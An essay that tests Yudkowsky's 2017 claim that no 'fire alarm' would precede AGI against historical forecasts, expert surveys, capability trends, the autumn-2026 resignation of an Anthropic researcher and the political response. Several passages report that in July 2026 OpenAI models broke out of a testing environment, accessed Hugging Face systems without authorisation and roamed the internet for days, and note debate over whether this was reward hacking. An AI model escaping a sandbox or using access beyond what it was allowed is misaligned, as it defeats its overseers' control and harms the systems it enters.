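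*Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, quotes a letter from these years in which Szilard anticipates Yudkowsky's essay. Szilard feared that action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Yet the physicists who thought his scheme unworkable were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. In December 1938 Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he cancelled the withdrawal.

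That discovery changed the forecasts of people who understood it, but not all in the same direction. Szilard wanted to keep any work on a chain reaction secret, and told Fermi so in a message in early 1939. Fermi replied "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It web page accompanying a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Fermi then called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

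The essay's statement that Fermi was 90% confident a chain reaction was impossible comes from a story told some twenty years later by Szilard, who had been on the other side of the argument. Fermi doubted a chain reaction because he thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons. He could measure this, and by mid-March his group and Szilard's had found about two neutrons for each split, which made a chain reaction look just possible. A news release of 24 February had already quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly there, so he held his 10% estimate of the chance for a few weeks at most. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi put nuclear power fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation.

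In August 1939, Einstein and Szilard, two of the most alarmed experts, warned President Roosevelt in a letter that it was "almost certain" that a nuclear chain reaction could be achieved "in the immediate future" (Library of Congress, 2020). Fermi's team achieved one forty months later, on 2 December 1942. Despite the authoritative warning, the government began slowly. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and its first promise of money was $6,000 for graphite. Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

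The bomb was harder to foresee than the reactor. Weart writes that Bohr, Fermi and the French team under Frédéric Joliot all thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb they had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235, and nobody had discovered plutonium. In the spring of 1940, physicists worked out that both routes were feasible, but the findings stayed unpublished, so anyone relying on the journals would have missed the most important discoveries. This is the best historical support for Yudkowsky's view that only the best-informed people can see how close an invention is.

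### Beyond the famous surprises

People remember these three remarks because they turned out to be wrong, so the remarks can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong. The essay needs to compare how often experts say "decades" when an invention is near with how often they say it when the invention is far off. Suppose they say it 90% of the time when an invention really is decades away and 60% of the time when it is less than five years away. Someone who starts with a 20% chance that the invention is near should lower that to about 14% on hearing an expert say "decades". Yudkowsky thinks the two rates are closer than that, which may be true, but his examples all come from inventions that were near, so they give no evidence of how often experts said "decades" and were right.

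Larger collections of forecasts give a more mixed picture. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in a 2002 paper, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Computing was easier to forecast because it had improved at a steady rate for decades. The list also shows that forecasters often expect inventions too early, an error that the essay's examples don't include.

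The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Long before that, the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal output to technology and then to thought itself. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that he predicted progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. The coal trend was real, but Adams had no good reason to believe that it measured progress in technology or thought.

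Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend more on such assumptions about history than on technical knowledge. If so, AI researchers have less authority on the question than politicians tend to give them. This is a fair warning about forecasts fifty years out, but it applies less to forecasts for the next few years, which measurements can quickly prove wrong.

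Sudden jumps do happen. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, examined nearly forty technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten contained a clear jump worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the jump in explosive power that came with the first nuclear weapons. The group looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technological trends is probably lower than a quarter. Even a jump may come with warning. The first atomic bomb came more than six years after physicists learned that uranium could split.

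### The panel and the pronouns

A panel of eminent researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Two eventually answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other named Winograd schemas.

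A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In the best-known example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. People know at once that "it" is the trophy, and that "it" would be the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small". Guessing between the two gets half of the answers right, and the best programs at the time of the panel scored between 50% and 60%. The panellist felt quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years.

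A few months later, Yudkowsky recalls, there was an unexpected breakthrough, though it fell short of 80%. He also cites a paper, submitted within 44 days of the conference, that reported up to 70%, but he did not think it was the breakthrough he remembered. He thought the forecaster might be getting nervous with a year to go, which puts the deadline at around the end of 2018. The prediction held until then. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019. By the end of that year, several systems had passed 90%, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later review by Vid Kocijan and colleagues.

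Yudkowsky cares more about the silence before the two answers, which he took as a sign that the panel had not thought its long forecasts through. But he asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which is much harder to name than any impossible feat. A person can be sure that nobody will build a city on Mars in the next ten years without knowing the smallest thing a rocket company will fail to do in the next two. So the silence may only mean that the panellists were unsure exactly where the limit of what was possible lay, and AGI could still have been well beyond it. The silence does suggest that they had not thought much about where that limit was, and a field that does not know this will find it hard to notice how fast the limit is moving.

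### One question, two dates

The 2016 survey has the same weakness. Its median estimates were 44 years for every task and 121 for every occupation. Readers of the essay soon pointed to the order of the questions as a cause of the gap. Respondents who were asked about all occupations had first estimated dates for four particular occupations, and then for one that they expected to be automated especially late. A person who has just said that one job will last sixty years can't consistently give a shorter time for all jobs.

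Question order probably explains much of the gap, though nobody can say how much without asking the questions in a different order. This explanation doesn't make the answers more useful, because if a few warm-up questions can move the median by decades, the respondents had no firm estimate.

Later surveys found the same gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues put both questions to a much larger group. The 2,778 respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and of machines being able to do every occupation by 2116. In a similar survey a year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The forecast for tasks had barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in a single year.

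ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys, so respondents to the later one were presumably reacting to what they had seen. The typical researcher changed their mind a good deal, whereas Yudkowsky had expected people's uncertainty to stay much the same through each breakthrough. The two wordings of the question still produced forecasts 69 years apart.

### Is the timing still unclear in 2026?

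Unlike Wright and Fermi, forecasters today have measurements that have risen steadily for years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the best-known of these in March 2025 as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and found the length of task that each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly one hour.

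Anyone could have extended that line another twenty-one months, to December 2026, when three more doublings would give eight hours, or about one working day. The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the extrapolation was close, and if anything too cautious. It was much more accurate than the essay would lead one to expect.

But the trend does not give a date for AGI, because people disagree about what length of task would count. AI would reach a threshold of one month of work (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2029 if task length doubles every seven months, and about a year sooner if it doubles every four months. Someone who thinks AGI also requires physical skill, or the ability to learn a job over years, can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect AGI to take decades. Anyone who treats the trend as a measure of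 general intelligence would repeat Adams's mistake.

The laboratories' own figures are not much easier to interpret. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress from AI helping with the research (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). One new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. Both statements could be true if that help has kept the trend from slowing down, but the people with the best view of the laboratory's progress do not describe it consistently.

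OpenAI published less reassuring figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown. The figures cover only OpenAI's models, tested on its own code, and lower loss has no simple relation to new abilities. But the acceleration was a surprise, and loss was one of the quantities that researchers had thought they could predict best.

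Outsiders also learned of this surprise late. The acceleration had been going on for most of a year before OpenAI published the record, which it was not obliged to do. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released. An outside forecaster is therefore somewhat like a physicist reading the journals in late 1940, although today's laboratories release products every few months that reveal a good deal about what they can do.

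Yudkowsky was therefore too pessimistic about forecasting AI's abilities a year or two ahead, at least where a steady trend exists. He has been closer to right about AGI itself, since well-informed people can look at the same measurements and still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. The quantities that matter most may also change inside a company before anyone outside hears of it.

People also disagree about what would count as AGI, a difficulty the Wrights and Fermi did not have. Everyone could agree on what it meant for an aeroplane to fly, and Fermi's instruments could show that a chain reaction was sustaining itself. Even if people could predict exactly what AI will be able to do each year, some uncertainty about when AGI will arrive would remain.

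## Has anything since 2017 worked as a fire alarm for AGI?

The nine years since the essay have produced several candidates for the alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come. He predicted that no sign that "everyone knows and agrees on" would come before AGI, which gives four questions to ask about each candidate:

- Common knowledge: did people know about the sign, and know that everyone else knew?
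- Agreement: did they stop arguing about what it meant?
- Timing: did it come before AGI?
- Permission: did it make some particular action generally acceptable?

If "everyone" means every person, the forecast cannot be wrong, since somebody will dispute any sign. Ordinary fire alarms would not meet that standard either, since many people ignore them. A fairer standard is whether most people, including those with the power to act, took the sign as a good enough reason to do something.

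### Candidates from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months almost everyone who followed the news had heard of it and knew that others had too. Sceptics had implied that they would believe AGI was near once a system seemed clever in conversation, and to many people ChatGPT did. But people disagreed about what this meant. One reader, commenting on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, asked whether ChatGPT was therefore already an AGI or whether their own perception was wrong. Machine-learning researchers brought their forecasts forward, but people usually responded to ChatGPT by using it or building a competitor.

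In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter whose signatories called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed this request for a specific action, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Yudkowsky had expected prestigious laboratory heads to keep writing articles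 against such fears until the end. Some did, notably Yann LeCun at Meta, but Yudkowsky did not suggest in his essay that the leaders of three top laboratories would publicly endorse the fears.

The signatories could agree on the statement because it leaves out most of what they disagreed about. It gives no date, probability or policy. Even Hinton's own estimates of the risk have varied. He has put it at 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, at more than 50%. The statement made it more respectable to talk about extinction, but it gave officials no guidance on what to do next.

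### A resignation in September

The events of autumn 2026 came much closer to an alarm. In July, OpenAI models had already broken out of a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The same day, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted about wondering "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

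A few hours later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by MPR News.

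In one of the seven posts, Coxon described pluralistic ignorance almost exactly. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible, but he heard the same people express fear in private.

Others had resigned with much the same message. According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 got 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million, while Coxon's first post had 169 million by 13 September. Zeteo reported in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that the story dominated headlines and cable news. The celebrity news site TMZ also covered it, in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026).

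Since the message was old, something else must explain the difference. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face incident and results such as Navier–Stokes had already led people outside the industry to start wondering whether they should care. Paddo gives more weight to the replies, in which Coxon's colleagues said he was right. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody can test which mattered more in September.

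Some of the reach was planned. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for warning about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that this looks like an orchestrated campaign by a group Coxon had belonged to before he joined either company. Lambert sees ordinary, opportunistic coordination with the press, and thinks nobody involved expected the posts to spread so far.

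If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence about AI, because the man feared AGI before he took the job, not because of what he saw there. But a resignation need not be spontaneous to create common knowledge. People install fire alarms on purpose, and an alarm does not have to be good evidence of fire. In Yudkowsky's terms, the summer's incidents and the mathematics were smoke. The resignation added little evidence of its own, but everyone could see everyone else reacting to it. The trigger was a person speaking out, which Grace had thought more likely than a technical milestone.

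### "I agree with Jacob"

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

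Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said extreme caution was now needed. On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding a view reveal it once they see others doing so. The pattern resembles Grace's account of people leaving a smoky building one after another.

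Their agreement carries some weight because they know what their companies' models can do, and several had an obvious commercial reason to stay quiet. But Lambert, who talks to many of them, describes a "religious energy" at the laboratories, especially Anthropic, and thinks it distorts their forecasts. In such a place, people who aren't worried may be the ones hiding their opinions. Lambert believes a substantial group of laboratory employees share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

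The agreement also didn't extend to what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before his CNN interview, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told people what they were supposed to do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon had raised the idea of a ban, though ordinary readers couldn't impose one themselves.

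By the middle of September, senior people at Anthropic had spoken publicly about the danger to an enormous audience and gone on building, which is awkward for the essay's social claim. Stanciuc's explanation is that none of them believes they can stop alone, because stopping would leave the lead to whoever worries least. Permission to be afraid does not remove that obstacle, since a company would also need some assurance that its competitors would stop.

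### What the public and the politicians did

Most Americans were worried before any of this. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The two polls can't be used to measure a rise in fear, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% held that opinion, while 8% thought development was too slow.

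If half the country already thought AI might destroy humanity, the resignation cannot have worked mainly by informing people of the danger. It may have shown them how many others shared their fear, which is what an alarm is supposed to do. But these figures measure only people's own opinions, while common knowledge depends on what people think everybody else believes. The figures also don't show whether people think AGI is close.

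There is some evidence that voicing the fear can still be embarrassing. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes going to a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx and asking why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centres had so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Wennerberg concludes that very few people outside a small community take the warnings very seriously. Marx's audience is hardly typical, though, since Marx regards the apocalypse as a science-fiction story that helps AI companies sell their products. The laughter is also compatible with the polls, because a person can tell a pollster that extinction is likely and then, as SmarterArticles describes, go back to asking a chatbot to draft an email.

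Politicians reacted quickly, at least in words. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". Charlie Angus (2026) wrote in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* that for the first time in memory both Democrats and Republicans were talking about the need for action. By early November Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill for a federal agency that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Sanders had been drafting a pause bill before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can explain the bill only in part.

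Three other proposals have attracted more attention. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three was law as of 4 December.

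President Trump changed course more visibly than anyone in Congress. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Twenty days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

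The president set up a task force on something he had called a hoax three weeks earlier, so he plainly no longer found it comfortable to ignore. He has not accepted any policy that would slow a laboratory down. The events of the autumn made it acceptable for politicians to say they were worried and to propose responses, but none of these has become the agreed response, as leaving the building is for a fire alarm.

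Even some of the most worried people don't expect the federal government to act on what has happened so far. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that superintelligence might arrive by early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or something close to one, within six to twelve months. Yet even two months after the resignation, he recommends lobbying the federal government for one only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Until then he would rather lobby the laboratories and California. Federal legislation might also come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, after Jurkovic thinks superintelligence might arrive.

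### Those who heard it and were not convinced

In November six philosophers and computer scientists argued against alarm about AGI in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026). They call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious, arguing that the fear depends on AGI arriving soon and that there is no good reason to expect this. The main argument for expecting it, made by Alan Chan and colleagues, including Hinton and Bengio, is that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and then improve itself very fast. Hattiangadi and colleagues answer that progress could stall because of hardware, data, model design or training environments, and might also need discoveries about the mind that nobody has made. They add that nobody can give a precise route to AGI, and that anyone who knew one would already have built it.

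Hattiangadi and colleagues make a reasonable point about bottlenecks, and Google DeepMind's report that AI had not significantly sped up its progress gives that point some support. But they go much further and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe must be minuscule. Nobody can know that a lot is missing without knowing what is missing. They call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", which doesn't show that it is false. They also ask why machines should work out how to build something cleverer than people when people can't. That question has less force after Navier–Stokes, since AI has begun to solve problems that the people who built it couldn't.

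This response fits Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction rather well. He wrote that shortly before AGI arrived, some experts would still protest that they did not know how to build it. People would say the same thing if AGI were fifty years away, so his being right about this doesn't make Hattiangadi and colleagues wrong.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also classify the July incident as reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers did not intend, and they hold OpenAI fully responsible for removing safeguards and supervising the models badly. They think the incident shows that a company was careless and does not support the idea that more capable models will destroy humanity. Others took it as a sign that control was slipping, and the dispute resembles the one over AlphaGo. Hattiangadi and colleagues are alarmed instead by the energy that the AI race consumes, because they think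 it could hasten irreversible climate change.

Other critics reject the talk of extinction but not the call for action. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks people should debate the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure or biological disasters. The security experts in Peter Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents justify tighter oversight but not panic. On 23 November, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) was still distinguishing AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. People with these views could form part of a fairly broad majority for regulation, but its members would not agree that AGI is near, and many would support regulation for other reasons.

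### Was it the panic he predicted?

Yudkowsky also predicted that if the general public ever panicked, the panic would be based on terrible reasoning, start with a Hollywood film, focus on fairly trivial dangers, and match the real timing of AGI only by coincidence.

He was wrong about the film. The fear started with a researcher's resignation from a leading laboratory, and people talked about human extinction, the danger Yudkowsky himself fears most. The timing doesn't look like pure coincidence either. If Lambert is right, a very similar resignation in February failed to spread the fear partly because AI had not yet done what it did that summer. Luck probably decided that it happened in the second week of September rather than in, say, November. Nobody can check whether the fear matches the real timing of AGI until AGI arrives.

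Lambert has a better case on the quality of the reasoning. He thinks the most extreme views spread because fear sells and is the simplest story to tell. The figure that spread most widely, Hubinger's 10%, is one man's estimate, and most of the people who repeated it had no way to judge it. But they were relying on the person whose job is to know, as people sensibly do with most technical dangers.

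The technology journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the reaction a panic and argues that the press was distracting people from a deadlier problem, regulators that no longer function. There was certainly panic in the headlines, but there may have been none outside them. People kept using chatbots, Congress drafted bills and the companies kept training models.

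The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. In early September he said he was founding an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed to join its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern. Yudkowsky expected people in that state of mind to say "later", but Gowers took his uncertainty as a reason to start thinking about the question, and said so publicly.

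### Did AGI come first?

If AGI already existed by September 2026, Coxon's resignation came too late to count against the forecast that no fire alarm would precede AGI, however well the resignation met the other criteria.

Some people think AGI did exist by then. The economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. The essay offers some support for that view. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics saying, shortly before the end, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation, and AI now does both. Anyone who uses those abilities as the test can say that AGI arrived before the alarm, though others can use a stricter definition and say it has not arrived. Hattiangadi and colleagues think that nobody knows how to build AGI.

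The resignation came before AGI under one definition of the term and after it under another, so further facts about September won't settle the dispute.

For practical purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the warning came before the systems people fear. Yudkowsky wrote as if the arrival of AGI would be the end, leaving no time to act. Coxon, Hubinger and Jurkovic fear superintelligence, which they all describe as still ahead. If they are right, a warning that came after AGI, under a generous definition of the term, could still be in time.

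### Has the alarm sounded?

Angus says that the bells are ringing, but Yudkowsky's colleagues have used more careful language. A week after the resignation, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that people must immediately heed the warning signs. That sounds more like a description of smoke, which people can still ignore, than of a fire alarm. The next day, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that a lot had changed in a year and that "we need all hands on deck". Their call for help suggests that no alarm has yet moved everyone to act.

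By the fairer standard, the forecast has held through December 2026. The resignation came close to common knowledge, closer than anything before it except perhaps ChatGPT. But informed people still dispute whether AGI is near, and no action has become generally accepted. An alarm would have to meet all four criteria, so failing these two is enough for the forecast to hold, whichever definition of AGI is right.

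The prediction that there would be no fire alarm has held, but by a smaller margin than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that there would never be a time before the end when people could talk about AGI being imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened". Senior staff at the leading laboratories and senators of both parties seem to have reached that point in September. He did allow that there might be more events like Stuart Russell openly joining the worried side, and that they might somehow change the situation, though he could not see how.

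Yudkowsky had also assumed that permission to speak and permission to act would arrive together, as they do with a fire alarm. In 2026 people gained permission to speak but not to act. Congress could still change that. If it passed a law that let the government stop a dangerous model, and both parties and most of the companies accepted it, Yudkowsky would have been wrong about the most important part of his forecast, even if Hattiangadi and Pinker never changed their minds.

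## Can warning signs be chosen in advance?

Since 2017, people have tried to supply what Yudkowsky said was missing: a convincing alarm, its lead time, and a list of the work that should wait for it. A computer scientist listed possible signs, two researchers designed a method for finding better ones, and AI companies promised to take specific actions when their models crossed specific thresholds.

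### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published his list in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He had grown tired of exchanges in which he said AGI was a long way off and others said it could come in five years, as he explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). Coal miners used to carry canaries because bad air would overcome the bird before it overcame them. Etzioni looked for abilities that could serve the same purpose. If AI acquired one, AGI was a lot closer than people had thought. If it did not, AGI was still hypothetical, and "decades, maybe even centuries out". He named four:

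- Framing problems: a program that decides what it needs to learn, labels the data and defines what counts as an error. In 2020 people did all of this for it.
- Driving: a car that drives as well as a person, even in unusual situations, such as when someone in a wheelchair crosses the street.
- Medicine: an AI doctor that interviews patients, considers complications and consults other doctors, as well as reading scans.
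- Conversation: an assistant like Amazon's Alexa that can hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic.

He left out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because he thought a machine that really passed it would already have human-level intelligence.

AI systems had already made progress on conversation when Etzioni chose it as one of his "canaries", or warning signs. As evidence that this sign had not yet appeared, he reported that Alexa could not solve the trophy puzzle, a Winograd schema like those Yudkowsky's panellist had named. But Alexa was a household product, and the best research systems could already solve most such puzzles. That October he told Stanford HAI that the canaries had not yet fallen, and that GPT-3 did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He said that if he were asked to run a true Turing test, he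 would start with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT.

Looking back on 2023, Etzioni told GeekWire that the biggest surprise was "the emergence of general tools", which people could talk to about anything. He described this as a surprise rather than a warning, though it was almost exactly what would count as the fourth canary collapsing, and that canary has certainly collapsed by now.

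It is harder to say whether the driving canary has died. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes. But the taxis work only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, and Etzioni wrote that limited self-driving cars should be on the road well before this canary died.

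AI doctors are in a similar position. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Google researchers had actors describe symptoms by text message to a primary care doctor or an AI system called AMIE. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on most measures of the consultation. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor. Etzioni's AI doctor would have to handle a wide range of tasks and unforeseen circumstances, and a consultation with an actor covers only some of them.

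Etchemendy, the Stanford philosopher who interviewed Etzioni, considered the problem-framing canary the best of the four, and evidence about it conflicts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research tasks in which the model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. The same month, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported that two slightly older models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, with the better model achieving 15% of the human method's gain. In both studies, people still chose the goal. AI can now do much of what Etzioni meant by framing a learning problem, but it's unclear whether it can do the rest.

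One of the four warning signs has appeared, and people could argue for years about whether the other three have. A miner could see whether a canary had collapsed, but terms like "human-level" and "substantive" are much more open to dispute. A sceptic can always point to whatever the machine still gets wrong.

The list also depends on AI acquiring human abilities in a certain order. Etzioni himself gave a reason to doubt that it will when he wondered whether deep learning might be an alternative route to intelligence, as different from the human one as a Boeing 747 is from a bird. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem while people were still disputing whether it could drive. Unmet milestones on the list are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away, because AI might become dangerous without first learning to do a doctor's job.

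### "Ample time"

Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design robust off-switches and identify red lines that AI should not cross. He didn't say how many years that would be or why we should expect to have them. He thought talk of AI catastrophe before then was a distraction from problems such as unemployment and biased credit scoring, and he compared preparing for it anyway to Pascal's wager.

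Daniel Kokotajlo's *Response to Oren Etzioni* (2020), written within days, accepted most of the canaries. Kokotajlo agreed that a program that framed its own learning problems would mean AGI was probably very close, and guessed that such a program was more than ten years away. But for each canary, he asked whether people shouldn't start preparing before it appeared. Etzioni had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was imminent, so he could hardly also promise plenty of time to prepare once they appeared. Kokotajlo thought preparation might take many years, and that it was naive to expect off-switches and red lines to be enough.

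In the first months of covid, he compared Etzioni's plan to refusing to fund the Centers for Disease Control until a local epidemic began spreading. The comparison works because an outbreak is a good warning sign, but people who see one can still be too late to train epidemiologists. A reader added that some safety work is useful only if it comes early. For example, researchers need to find out which of several approaches to AI is easiest to make safe before the field commits to one.

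Kokotajlo was right about the logic, but Etzioni has so far looked closer to right about the length of time. If the conversation canary died by the end of 2023, about three years have passed since, and many people would say AGI still has not arrived. But nobody treated the canary's death as the moment to start building off-switches. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. That summer Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress was considering after the incident had already shown the need for an off-switch.

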